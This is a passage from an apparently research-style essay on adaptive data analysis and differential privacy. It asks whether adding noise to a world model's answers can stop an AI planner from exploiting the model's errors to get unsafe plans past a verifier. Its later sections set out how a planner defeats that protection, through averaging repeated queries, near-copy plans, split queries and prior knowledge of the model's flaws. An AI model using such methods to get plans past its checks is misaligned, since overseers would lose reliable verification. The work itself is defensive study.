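4. Replace the fresh record by the distribution: E[A(S)(x′)] = E[φ(P)]. **Independence enters again**, because x′ must be independent of S and therefore of φ. This step also requires that the distribution behind the records is the one that defines the true answer.

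5. Combine the steps to get E[φ(S)] ≤ e^ε · E[φ(P)] + δ. Subtract E[φ(P)] from both sides and use φ(P) ≤ 1. The sample average exceeds the true one by at most e^ε − 1 + δ in expectation.

6. Apply the same argument to 1 − φ, which also lies between 0 and 1, to get the bound in the other direction.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.105.

In the vote example, replacing one record changes each correlation by at most 2/n = 0.0002. Across all 2,500 correlations, the shift has length at most √2,500 × 0.0002 = 0.01, or 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. Two normal distributions whose centres are 0.2 standard deviations apart give any event probabilities that differ by at most 0.08, so the answers satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.08. The theorem then limits the gap to 8 percentage points, and the actual gap is about 3. For exact answers, the same calculation gives δ = 1, so the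 theorem puts no limit on the gap.

Noise protects against overfitting only if the records are also independent. Suppose the 10,000 records are 100 independent records, each copied 100 times. Replacing one copy leaves the other 99 in place, so the swap in step 3 no longer works. The sample correlations now have a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise of 0.05 does little to hide them. The vote would score over 99.9 percent on the sample and still 50 percent on new records, even though the privacy guarantee for single records would be unchanged.

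### From average to worst-case error

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a bound on the average gap does not guarantee that each answer is accurate. Dwork and colleagues therefore proved a stronger version. If A satisfies the definition with δ = 0 and ε ≤ τ/2, and n is at least 12·ln(4/β)/τ², then the gap exceeds τ with probability at most β. For τ = β = 0.05, this requires ε ≤ 0.025 and about 21,000 records, compared with 738 for a single query chosen in advance.

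Their version for δ > 0 requires δ = exp(−4·ln(8/β)/τ), which is about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ for the same τ and β. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues later improved the dependence on δ exponentially and extended the result to other queries that no single record can change much. The proof by Jung and colleagues is simpler and gives better constants. Their transfer theorem starts from two properties of a mechanism: it is (ε, δ)-private, and all its answers are within α of the sample averages except with probability β. Then for any positive c and d, every answer is within

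α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the truth, except with probability β/c + δ/d. The term α covers the noise and e^ε − 1 covers what the answers reveal about the sample. The analyst can choose c and d to trade a smaller error for a higher chance of failure.

More noise raises α and lowers ε, and balancing the two determines how the required sample size n grows with the number of queries k. Ignoring logarithmic factors, adding noise of standard deviation σ to each of k answers gives a total ε of about √k/(nσ), because one record changes an answer by at most 1/n. Accurate answers require σ to be no larger than about τ, and the transfer theorem requires the same of ε. Setting both equal to τ gives n ≈ √k/τ².

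The obvious alternative to adding noise is to split the data into k parts and answer each of the k queries from a fresh part, which needs a sample proportional to k. The table compares the sample sizes the two methods need for 95 percent confidence that all k answers are right to within 0.1. The figures for noise come from optimizing the formula by Jung and colleagues for the Gaussian mechanism, and those for splitting come from Hoeffding's inequality.

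| Number of queries | All chosen in advance | Fresh part for each query | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 410 | 41,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 | 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 640 | 6,400,000 | 930,000 |

By this calculation, adding noise starts to need less data than splitting at around 300 queries and 145,000 records. Jung and colleagues say that earlier versions of the theorem beat splitting only for enormous datasets, and that this was a major reason the theory had little impact on practice.

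Splitting the data compares better with adding noise when an analyst adapts only a few times. The majority vote involves 2,501 queries, but earlier answers shape a later query only once. An analyst who flips the predictors on 5,000 records and scores the vote on the other 5,000 gets an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and needs no noise. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that the best method depends largely on the number of rounds of adaptation. Dwork and colleagues have an algorithm whose required sample size grows in proportion to the number of rounds and only logarithmically with the number of queries. It uses noise to detect when one part of the data has stopped being reliable and then moves to a fresh part, so the analyst need not know where the rounds begin.

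### A holdout set that analysts can reuse

A holdout set is data an analyst sets aside to check results. Strictly, it is reliable for only one check, or for a list of checks fixed in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used the theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* to design a holdout set that can be reused many times. The analyst sees all the training data but can access the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

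For each query, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If the difference is below a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with added noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. Because most checks reveal almost nothing about the holdout set, the number of queries can be exponential in n, provided the number that overfit stays below about n².

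The paper tests this on synthetic data with 10,000 attributes and 10,000 records in each of the training and holdout sets. In the first experiment, the labels are coin flips, unrelated to any attribute. The analyst keeps attributes whose correlations with the label have the same sign on both sets and are at least 0.01 in size, selects the k with the largest training correlations, and builds a classifier from their signs. With an ordinary holdout set and k = 500, the classifier appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on both sets.

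A short calculation reproduces that number. An attribute's correlation exceeds one standard deviation in a given direction with probability 0.159, so about 10,000 × 2 × 0.159² ≈ 500 attributes pass both checks by luck. Their average correlation is about 0.015 on each set. The total vote for a record has a mean of 500 × 0.015 ≈ 7.6 and a standard deviation of 22.4, so it is correct with probability Φ(0.34) = 0.633. The holdout set failed because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

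With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and its reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of its true accuracy. The difference between an attribute's training and holdout correlations has a standard deviation of only 0.014, well below the threshold, so for most attributes the analyst would have learned nothing from the holdout set.

The second experiment tested whether the method also hides real patterns. Twenty of the attributes had a mean of 0.06 times the label, so their true correlation was about six times the sampling error. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, without overfitting. The best possible classifier on these data would be right about 61 percent of the time.

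The experiments used looser settings than the proof allows, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. For 10,000 queries, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, their simplest bound requires about two million holdout records per unit of budget. The experiments are evidence that the method works against one natural strategy at 10,000 records, but they do not extend the guarantee to that size. A more hostile analyst might do better against the method.

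### How much the answers reveal

The holdout paper also explains the result in terms of information. The max-information between the sample S and the output Y is the logarithm, to base 2, of the largest factor by which seeing an output can raise the probability of any particular sample:

I_∞(S; Y) = log₂ max Pr[S = s | Y = y] / Pr[S = s].

If the max-information between the sample and the output is b bits, any event involving both is at most 2^b times as likely as it would be if they were independent. One such event is choosing a query whose answer on the sample is misleading. If this happens with probability p when the query is chosen without seeing the answers, it happens with probability at most 2^b · p when the query is chosen after seeing them. An approximate version of the bound allows a small extra probability β.

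Max-information adds up over successive analyses, and further computation on an output cannot increase it. Pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, limits it to 1.44·εn bits for any distribution of samples. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 144 bits, which is a factor of about 10⁴³. If the records are independent draws from P, a much better bound applies:

1.44 · (ε²n/2 + ε√(n·ln(2/β)/2)) bits.

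When β is one in a million, this is 4.6 bits, or a factor of 24, so independence accounts for nearly all of the protection in this example.

Noise is only one way to keep max-information low. An algorithm that returns 20 yes/no answers has at most 2²⁰ possible outputs, so summing over them shows that it raises the chance of a misleading query by a factor of at most about a million. For a gap of 0.05 on 10,000 records, the chance is still below 10⁻¹⁵. The majority vote goes wrong because its analyst receives far more information. The exact signs of 2,500 correlations can carry up to 2,500 bits, so the same bound cannot rule out a gap of 0.155, even though a blind query has a gap that large with a probability of only about 2⁻⁶⁹².

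Jung, Ligett, Shenfeld and colleagues explain the same protection in Bayesian terms. If someone discarded the sample after the last answer and drew a new one from the posterior distribution (the distribution of samples given everything the analyst saw), the new sample would have the same joint distribution with the answers as the old one. The answers would therefore be as likely to be close to the new sample's averages as to the old sample's. But the answers came before the redraw, so they could reliably match the new averages only if they were close to the average over the whole posterior.

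Accuracy on the sample therefore ties the answers to the posterior. Privacy, in turn, ties the posterior to P. By Bayes' rule,

Pr[xᵢ = x | answers] / P(x) = Pr[answers | xᵢ = x] / Pr[answers],

and for δ = 0 the right-hand side lies between e^−ε and e^ε. This again needs independent records, because otherwise learning xᵢ would also change the odds for the other records. The answers hardly change what an observer should believe about any one record, so the posterior average of a query stays near its average over P.

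In the majority vote, someone who knew only the exact signs could infer that a typical record in the sample agrees with the vote about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a new record. With noise, the 65 percent falls to 53 percent. In a separate 2019 paper, Ligett and Shenfeld defined a condition on how far the answers move the posterior and showed that, asymptotically, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a mechanism to generalize on adaptive queries of this kind.

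### Limits on any mechanism

In general, no other way of adding noise could do much better than √k. Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman (2014), and then Thomas Steinke and Ullman (2015), proved that an efficient algorithm with n records cannot accurately answer more than roughly n² adaptive queries. The proof assumes standard cryptography, such as that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, and an adversarial analyst who knows the true distribution.

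Their attacks use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers developed to trace the source of leaked copies. The analyst asks queries whose accurate answers gradually reveal which records are in the sample. The final query treats those records differently from all others, so its sample average is far from the true value. Dwork and colleagues note that answering with exact sample averages fails much sooner. An analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset from exact answers to a number of queries proportional to n, all fixed in advance, and then overfit with one more query.

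Algorithms with unlimited computing time can do much better. Private multiplicative weights keeps an estimate of the whole distribution, answers from that estimate, and corrects the estimate when it doesn't match the data. The sample size it needs grows only with the logarithm of k, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible records, which is 2²⁵⁰¹ for 2,500 yes/no predictors and a yes/no label.

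Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, showed that this approach, too, is nearly optimal. Its sample size is within a factor of log(1/τ) of the smallest possible for algorithms that are accurate about both the sample and the distribution. They left open whether an algorithm that is accurate only about the distribution could use a smaller sample, by a factor of up to about 1/τ.

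*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) still describes the √k dependence as essentially tight, and instead asks whether someone can certify the results of an adaptive analysis with less data than the analysis used. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) states the earlier result as a guarantee that an analyst working through a private mechanism cannot overfit. This is a fair summary only if the privacy parameters are small, since the 65,000 noisy answers above also satisfy the definition for some ε and δ.

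Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, found an exception to the √k limit for distributions that resemble a known one. It applies when no record is more than 1/λ times as likely under P as under a reference distribution that both the analyst and the mechanism can sample from. For example, λ is 1/2 if the distribution of patients' characteristics is known and only a yes/no outcome is unknown. Huh's mechanism starts from the reference distribution and corrects its internal description only when an answer would differ too much from the sample's answer. The condition limits the number of corrections, so a short list of them determines every answer. Counting the possible lists then gives the guarantee, without differential privacy.

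The mechanism is efficient, and the sample it needs grows with log k, but also with 1/τ⁴ instead of 1/τ². At a tolerance of 0.05, 1/τ⁴ is 160,000 and 1/τ² is 400, so the older method may well need less data for moderate numbers of queries. The result also shows that the guarantee does not require added noise. The mechanism must limit what the answers reveal about the sample, and a known reference distribution makes that easier.

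### The three facts behind the guarantee

The guarantee for noisy answers rests on three facts, none of which a world model with a false assumption has to satisfy:

1. **A query chosen blind has a small error.** Hoeffding's inequality ensures this for a sample. Privacy only keeps an adaptive analyst's results close to those of a blind one, so if blind queries were often wrong, private ones would be too.

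2. **The secret is a random draw from the distribution that defines the truth.** The proof needs this when it exchanges a record in the sample for a fresh one, and again when it replaces the fresh record by the average over P.

3. **Each record moves an answer by at most 1/n.** This is why a modest amount of noise is enough. In the majority vote, where the correlation scale doubles the limit to 2/n, the noise of 0.05 was 250 times the largest effect of any one record, yet small enough to leave strong correlations visible.

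## Whether noise can hide a model's systematic errors

Adding noise to a model M's answers would protect a verifier if four premises held: (1) an optimizer does harm by choosing plans that M overrates, (2) it finds those plans through M's answers, (3) noise limits what the answers reveal, and (4) the noisy answers are still accurate enough for the verifier to tell a safe plan from an unsafe one. Noise provides a similar guarantee in data analysis, but that guarantee rests on three facts, each of which fails for a model with a false assumption.

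### Three facts that fail for a biased model

If a query is chosen without looking at a sample of 10,000 records, the probability that the sample's answer is off by more than 0.05 is below 10⁻²¹. The probability that a biased model overrates a plan chosen without looking at its answers is the base rate of overrated plans, which might be 1 percent. In the braking example it is 100 percent, because the fitted line gives the wrong stopping distance for every plan to brake from 30 metres per second on a wet road.

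The difference matters because leaked information can multiply this probability, by up to 24 in the earlier example of 4.6 bits. That would raise 10⁻²¹ to only 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is still negligible, but it could raise a base rate of 1 percent to 24 percent. At 6.6 bits the factor is 100, so with the same 1 percent base rate the optimizer could pick an overrated plan every time without exceeding the limit.

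The proof also swaps a record in the sample for a fresh one from P, but a world model has no such record to swap. The closest equivalent would be to draw a new model from a population of models whose errors average out to zero. Refitting the braking model to new dry-road stops does not do this, because every refit leaves out rain.

A little noise is enough to hide the effect of one record on an average, but a false assumption can have a much larger effect. In the braking example, hiding the difference between a dry road and a wet one would take noise of around 34 metres, when the car has only 100 metres of road.

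Part of the old guarantee still holds. If the engineers fitted M to a sample and scaled the noise to the effect of a single record, the transfer theorem still limits how far an optimizer can exploit sampling error. In the braking example, sampling error accounts for 2 of the 59 metres by which M overrates the plan.

### Record-level noise leaves population facts visible

Noise scaled to single records is meant to hide what one record contributes, not what the data show about the population. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, say the aim is to learn nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population. In their example, a medical database shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may then raise a smoker's premiums. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of his privacy, because the study would have reached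 the same conclusion without his record. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) uses the same example and adds that any accurate analysis would have affected him in the same way.

Critics of the noise that the Census Bureau added to 2020 US census data predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the noise-protected data as with the 2010 data, and the critics took this as a sign of weak protection. Ten privacy researchers replied in a June 2021 letter, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, that the noise had worked as intended, because the link between name, place and ethnicity is a fact about the population.

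Noise that masks the influence of any single record usually does not hide a model's bias. Suppose M estimates a plan's chance of success from 1,000 records, and the records give 0.8 because their source differs from W, where the chance is 0.5. Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 then has a scale of 0.01, so the optimizer almost always receives an answer close to 0.8. The probability that the noise pushes the answer below 0.65, the midpoint between 0.5 and 0.8, is ½e⁻¹⁵, or less than one in a million.

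*Differentially Private Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (2020) gives a general formula for how fast the protection disappears. It applies to a private test that must decide which of two distributions produced a dataset. Apart from a term for ordinary sampling uncertainty, the test's probability of error for δ = 0 is guaranteed to be at least 0.45·e^(−10εD), where D is the average number of records in which matched samples from the two distributions differ. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.8, matched samples of 1,000 records differ in about 300 on average. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is then −300, so the guaranteed error is practically zero.

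The exception is an error that comes from very few records. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) points out that differential privacy protects information that only a few people hold. At ε = 0.1, for example, ten faulty records out of 10,000 can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 2.7. The noise both hides the error and keeps the faulty records from having much effect. It doesn't protect in this way against an assumption that shaped every record or that the designers wrote into M's equations.

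### Hiding an error also hides a true difference

A designer could instead scale the noise to the size of the error. Let M be a model that overrates a plan by b, and let M′ be the same model with that error corrected. If the answers from M and M′ are nearly indistinguishable, an optimizer cannot use them to detect the error. But one can prove in a few lines that this much noise makes the answers inaccurate.

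Let q be the query about the plan, with f_M′(q) = a and f_M(q) = a + b. Suppose the answers satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality for this pair of models, in both directions. Let E be the event that the answer is at least a + b/2.

1. If the model is M′ and E happens, the answer is too high by b/2 or more. Call the probability of this p′.

2. If the model is M and E does not happen, the answer is too low by more than b/2. Call the probability of this p.

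3. Under M, the probability of E is 1 − p. The inequality gives 1 − p ≤ e^ε·p′ + δ, and therefore p + e^ε·p′ ≥ 1 − δ.

4. Replace both p and p′ by the larger of the two. That larger probability is at least

(1 − δ) / (1 + e^ε).

So on at least one of the two models, the answer is off by b/2 or more with at least this probability. With δ = 0, this lower bound is 27 percent at ε = 1 and 47 percent at ε = 0.1, close to a coin toss. It falls to 5 percent at ε = 3, but by then one model can make an output 20 times as likely as the other does, so the noise hides little.

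The inequality in step 3 is well known. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, show that the definition of differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on the two kinds of error in a statistical test for telling two datasets apart. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the same limit directly. The whole argument is a simple case of Le Cam's two-point method, which statisticians use to prove that some quantities are impossible to estimate well, and which *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) still uses. For δ = 0, no better constant is possible, because a mechanism that returns the right one of the two scores with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the other score otherwise, has exactly the minimum error rate the bound allows.

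The same inequality limits a verifier that works from these answers. Suppose ε = 1 and the verifier approves a plan at most 5 percent of the time when the plan's score is 0.5. Then it approves the plan at most 13.6 percent of the time when the score is 0.8, since 0.05 × e ≈ 0.136. It therefore rejects at least 86 percent of such plans, which it should approve according to M's own scores.

Because M is wrong about this plan, an answer that is inaccurate about M could be accurate about W, but the mechanism's designer would have to know the true value to ensure this. A mechanism that answered 0.5 whichever model it held would satisfy the bound and be right about W, but somebody who knows that 0.5 is the true value can correct M. Without that knowledge, the mechanism has to treat a score of 0.8 caused by a flaw in M the same way as a score of 0.8 that the plan deserves.

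### One thousand plans

Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans, each with a true value of 0.5. M scores 990 of them correctly but overrates the other ten at 0.8. The planner asks about each plan once, receives M's score plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and picks the plan with the highest noisy score. A planner that picked at random would choose an overrated plan 1 percent of the time.

With σ = 0.05, the highest of the 990 ordinary answers is typically about 0.66, and the highest of the ten overrated ones is about 0.88. The planner almost always picks an overrated plan, with fewer than one exception in ten million.

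With σ = 0.3, the highest ordinary answer is typically about 1.47 and the highest overrated one about 1.26, so an ordinary plan usually wins. (A noisy score can exceed 1 even if the true value cannot.) To get the exact probability, measure the answers in standard deviations above 0.5, so that the overrated plans are centred on 1. An overrated plan wins with an answer of x if one of the ten lands on x and the other 999 answers all fall below it. Summing over x gives

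∫ 10·φ(x − 1)·Φ(x − 1)⁹·Φ(x)⁹⁹⁰ dx = 0.149,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function. The noise has cut the planner's success from near certainty to 15 percent, though this is still 15 times the base rate.

If the planner asks M about every plan 25 times and averages the answers, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√25 = 0.06. M overrates the ten plans by 0.3, which is five of these standard deviations, so the planner misses them only about three times in a million.

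| Noise σ | Overrated plan wins, 1 query per plan | Overrated plan wins, 25 queries per plan | One answer falls on the wrong side of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 15% | over 99.99% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 4.4% | 89% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 1.9% | 15% | 46% |

The last column gives the chance that a single answer about a plan is closer to the other score than to the plan's own, such as an answer above 0.65 for a plan that scores 0.5. Noise that holds the planner to 15 percent over 25 rounds also makes each answer little better than a coin toss for telling 0.5 from 0.8.

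A planner that uses earlier answers to choose what to ask next needs far fewer than 25,000 queries at σ = 0.3. It can ask about each plan once, keep the 100 with the highest answers, and ask about each of those another 25 times, for 3,500 queries in all. The 100 plans it keeps include about four of the ten overrated ones on average, and the chance that they include none is 0.8 percent. The planner ends up with an overrated plan about 99 percent of the time.

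Now suppose the ten plans really are worth 0.8. M's answers don't change, so the figures in the table don't either. At σ = 0.3 and one query per plan, the planner chooses one of the ten good plans 15 percent of the time, and the average true value of its choice is 0.545. Without noise, it would always choose a plan worth 0.8.

A designer might try to avoid this loss by giving noisy answers to the planner and exact ones to the verifier. Suppose the verifier approves any plan that M scores at 0.7 or higher. If the planner submits the 20 plans with the highest noisy answers at σ = 0.3, there is about a 78 percent chance that at least one is overrated, compared with 18 percent for 20 plans picked at random. The verifier approves every overrated plan it receives, because its exact answers contain the full error. Each verdict also reveals, without noise, whether M's score reaches 0.7. A planner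 that learns the verdicts and can submit as many plans as it likes no longer needs the noisy answers.

### Frozen noise

One defence against averaging is to draw the noise once per plan and return the same noisy answer whenever anyone asks about that plan. A planner that asks 25 times then learns no more than it would by asking once. If its 1,000 plans have nothing in common, it cannot do better than the 15 percent of a single pass.

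But real plans have near-copies. A delivery robot can leave a second later, or take the same route with one extra pause, and M will give nearly the same score with the same systematic error. Each variant counts as a new plan, so it gets a new noise draw, and averaging over 25 variants removes about as much noise as averaging over 25 repeats. Some planners produce near-copies even though they weren't designed to defeat the noise. The cross-entropy method, for example, samples new plans near its earlier best-scoring ones, which averages out the noise in that region.

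Statistical agencies have met the same problem. The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets the public query census data through an online tool, TableBuilder, which adds a small random whole number to each count. To prevent users from averaging out the noise, it adds the same number whenever two queries cover the same set of people. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, avoided this protection by asking for a total in pieces. For example, an attacker can find a district's population by asking how many residents are in some age bands and how many are in the rest, then adding the two answers. Each way of dividing the age bands gives new sets of people, and so new noise, but the true total stays the same. Twelve age bands can be divided in 2,047 ways, and averaging the resulting totals removes the noise.

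Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on a copy of the system that held other data, partly for ethical reasons. With noise between −2 and 2 and a synthetic column of 107 counts, the attack recovered 104 counts exactly using 100 queries per count. With 400 queries per count it recovered all of them, including small counts that the system reports as zero. On ages from an extract of the 1994 US census, with noise between −5 and 5, it recovered 93 percent using about 500 queries per count. They also found that, to withstand the attack, noise must grow with the square root of the number of queries, as the composition rules require, so noise of any fixed size eventually fails. A world model is vulnerable to the same attack if its scores are additive. If M predicts the total delay of a 12-leg route as the sum of the delays on its legs, a planner can ask about the legs in two groups, and there are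 2,047 ways to split them.

If frozen noise is tied to the wording of a query, rewording the query produces a new draw, but if it is tied to what the query refers to, the noise itself can reveal something about the secret. Diffix, a commercial system for querying confidential databases, added one layer of noise that depended on the text of each condition in a query and a second that also depended on which people matched the query. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that exploited both layers. It combined queries to cancel part of the noise, added logically redundant conditions to get new draws for what was effectively the same query, and used the second layer to learn about the people matched. On four real datasets, the attack inferred a private attribute with 93 to 97 percent accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. A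 version that targeted about 55 percent of the people was right 92 percent of the time with no more than 32 queries each. The paper concludes that limiting the number of queries would not have protected the system.

A more careful design would use a random function that varies slowly over the space of plans, so that similar plans get similar noise and averaging near-copies removes little of it. But the designer would have to decide in advance which plans M treats as alike, and recognise groups of queries that together reveal an exact answer. Dwork and Roth warn that if users can ask sufficiently rich questions, there may be no algorithm that can decide whether even two given queries form such a group.

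Frozen noise also adds errors. The noisy scores amount to a new fixed model, whose error on each plan is e(q) + Z(q). In the example with σ = 0.3, the highest frozen score is about 1.5, and 85 percent of the time it belongs to an ordinary plan that M scored correctly. A second query would probably expose this fluke if the noise were fresh, but with frozen noise it returns the same 1.5. If the verifier uses the frozen scores with a threshold of 0.7, it wrongly approves about 250 of the 990 ordinary plans and six of the ten overrated ones, which raises the share of plans wrongly approved from 1 percent without noise to about 26 percent.

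These false peaks mostly hurt a user who asks about each plan once and trusts the answer. An optimizer that averages M's answers over near-copies of a plan removes the false peaks along with the rest of the noise, leaving M's original error.

### Conditions under which hiding works

Noise does conceal systematic errors if the optimizer can make only a few queries. Suppose the planner in the example can query only 100 of the 1,000 plans, picked at random, and each only once. At σ = 0.3, it ends up with an overrated plan about 8 percent of the time. Without noise, it would do so whenever at least one of the ten overrated plans was among its 100, which happens about 65 percent of the time. Noise therefore meaningfully reduces the risk when an optimizer can run a simulation only a handful of times, or when a human reviewer answers only a few questions a week.

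By the composition rules, the required noise grows with the square root of k, the number of answers that the error affects. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.3 for one affected answer becomes 1.5 for 25 and 3 for 100. *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) describes an algorithm whose errors never exceed a fixed multiple of this square-root rate. Switching to another kind of noise is unlikely to make much difference. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how much protection can be lost over k answers in the worst case, and found that several kinds of noise give the same protection as Gaussian noise at similar variance.

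Only queries that the error affects count towards k. If M is wrong about one isolated plan and the planner asks about 1,000 plans once each, only one answer contains the error. Rare, unconnected errors are therefore the easiest to hide, while errors with a common cause are much harder. Suppose M leaves out rain and overrates every plan that involves driving in the wet by 0.3. A planner can ask once about each of 100 wet-road plans and 100 comparable dry-road plans, then compare the two averages. At σ = 0.3, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.042, so a gap of 0.3 is seven standard deviations. The planner can find this gap without repeating queries or asking about near-copies of a plan. It only has to observe that wet-road plans score well, and doesn't need to know that M is wrong. Most systematic errors can be expected to share a cause with others, because they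 come from missing or false assumptions.

Hiding the errors also works if they are much smaller than the differences between plans. Suppose ten plans are truly worth 0.9 and the others 0.5, and M's errors are around 0.05. With σ = 0.1, a planner that asks once about each plan still finds one of the ten good plans nearly every time, because the gap of 0.4 is four standard deviations, while the errors hardly influence its choice. But errors that small do little harm even without noise, since the planner would still pick a plan worth about 0.9. They matter more to a verifier with a strict threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, an error of 0.05 is enough to pass a plan worth 0.94, and noise of 0.1 would leave the verifier unable to tell 0.94 from 0.99.

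### Errors an optimizer can predict without asking

These calculations all assume that the planner's only knowledge of M's errors comes from the answers. The theory of data analysis makes a similar assumption about the sample. Smith allows the analyst to choose queries in any way, provided the choice depends on the mechanism's outputs "and not directly on the data". A curator can enforce this by withholding the records from the analyst. Even an analyst who knew the distribution P perfectly would not know in which direction a particular sample differed from it by chance.

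Locking away a model does not necessarily hide its systematic errors. Someone who knows that roads get wet and that M's developers collected their data on dry asphalt can work out the 34-metre shift in the braking example without a single query. Noise limits only what the model's answers add to what the optimizer already believes. Similarly, an insurer that already knows how smoking affects health loses nothing if a medical database gives only vague answers.

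A planner that knows something about where M goes wrong can undo much of the protection. Suppose it can guess which plans M handles badly and narrow the 1,000 down to 50 that include all ten overrated ones. If it picks one of the 50 at random, it has a 20 percent chance of choosing an overrated plan without asking M anything. If it asks about each of the 50 once, with the same noise of σ = 0.3, the chance rises to 69 percent. A planner without this knowledge, which has to ask about all 1,000, has a 15 percent chance.

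This condition is hardest to satisfy when the optimizer is capable. People who build a verifier usually simplify the world to make proofs or simulations tractable, while the AI system whose plans they check may have learned from far more data. If so, the AI system has more information about W than M contains, and can find where M's simplifications favour a plan. Smith mentions, without covering it, a Bayesian approach by Elder that adds the restriction that the mechanism should "know as much" as the analyst about the underlying distribution. This restriction is optional in data analysis, where the basic guarantee holds without it, but a world model needs something like it before noise can hide its systematic errors at all.

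An optimizer that knows less than M can still choose plans that M overrates if it learned from the same data. If its own model was also fitted to dry-road stops, it will overrate fast driving in the rain for the same reason as M. It will propose such plans without trying to exploit M's errors, and M will rate them too highly as well. In the example of 1,000 plans, suppose the planner's own estimates contain the same error of 0.3 on the same ten plans, plus independent errors of 0.05. It then picks an overrated plan almost every time without consulting M, so the noise on M's answers has no effect on its choice. The size of this effect depends on how closely the two systems' errors match, which engineers would have to measure for each pair. Shared training data, simulators or design assumptions make a match more likely.

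The protection from noise may also fade. Arbital discusses a proposal in which an AI system's uncertainty about its target keeps it away from plans for which the target is badly specified, and objects that this uncertainty disappears as the system learns. Noise on M's answers has the same weakness, because it makes the optimizer uncertain about M without correcting M. An optimizer that keeps learning about the world from other sources will rely less and less on M's answers to predict which bad plans M will approve.

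## Noise placed in the simulation or in the choice of plan

Noise added to M's answers protects so little because it leaves M's exact score unchanged, and an optimizer with enough queries can average the noise away. Engineers can also add noise to the events that M simulates, or to the final choice among plans. This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, so they could publish M and the size of the noise without losing it.

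### Averaging over nearby outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot's plan is a single number x, the time at which it should reach an automatic door. Real robots run early or late, so the engineers simulate an arrival at x + ξ, where ξ is a normal random number with mean zero and standard deviation s. They repeat the simulation many times and score the plan by the average,

f̄_M(x) = E[f_M(x + ξ)].

M's errors average in the same way. Suppose M overrates arrivals around some moment c by

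e(x) = h · exp(−(x − c)²/(2w²)),

which is a bump of height h and width w. The averaged error at the top of the bump is then

h · w/√(w² + s²).

Suppose M wrongly predicts that the robot can slip through the door at the instant it closes, with h = 0.3 and w = 0.05 seconds. Adding one second of noise to the arrival time reduces the error from 0.3 to 0.015. Suppose M also ignores a wet floor that makes the corridor slippery for much of an hour, with h = 0.3 and w = 600 seconds. The same noise leaves this error at 0.3 to five decimal places. Halving it would take about 17 minutes of noise, which would blur the score so much that it would be almost useless for deciding when the robot should arrive.

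Errors that depend on several exact conditions shrink faster, because the factor applies once for each condition. If an exploit depends on ten independent events each going a particular way, and the noise on each is as large as the room for deviation (s = w), the error falls by a factor of 32.

Repeating the query doesn't undo this, because the average of many runs converges on f̄_M(x), not on f_M(x). But the simulator has to use fresh random numbers. If it reuses the same 1,000 draws for every plan, a search can find plans that happen to suit those draws, which is ordinary overfitting to a sample.

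The noise also lowers the scores of good plans that need precision. If the robot really could slip through during a 0.05-second window, and doing so were worth 0.3, the noise would shrink that advantage to 0.015 as well. The lower score is correct if the real robot's timing varies by a second, since it would nearly always miss the window. If its timing is accurate to a hundredth of a second, the noise makes the planner reject a good plan.

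### Robots evolved with too little, matched and too much noise

Roboticists tested this idea long before learned world models became common. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) describes experiments with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulation from equations whose constants they fitted to measurements of the real robot. Starting from 64 random neural networks, an evolutionary algorithm searched for ones that could control the simulated robot. It made 1,000 evaluations, each consisting of two 20-second trials.

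The researchers used two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task, they ran the search five times with no noise in the simulation, five times with noise matching what they had measured on the robot, and five times with noise of twice the measured standard deviation. They then loaded the resulting 30 controllers onto the real robot. They gave each controller two marks out of ten, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely its real behaviour matched the simulation.

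| Noise in the simulation | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
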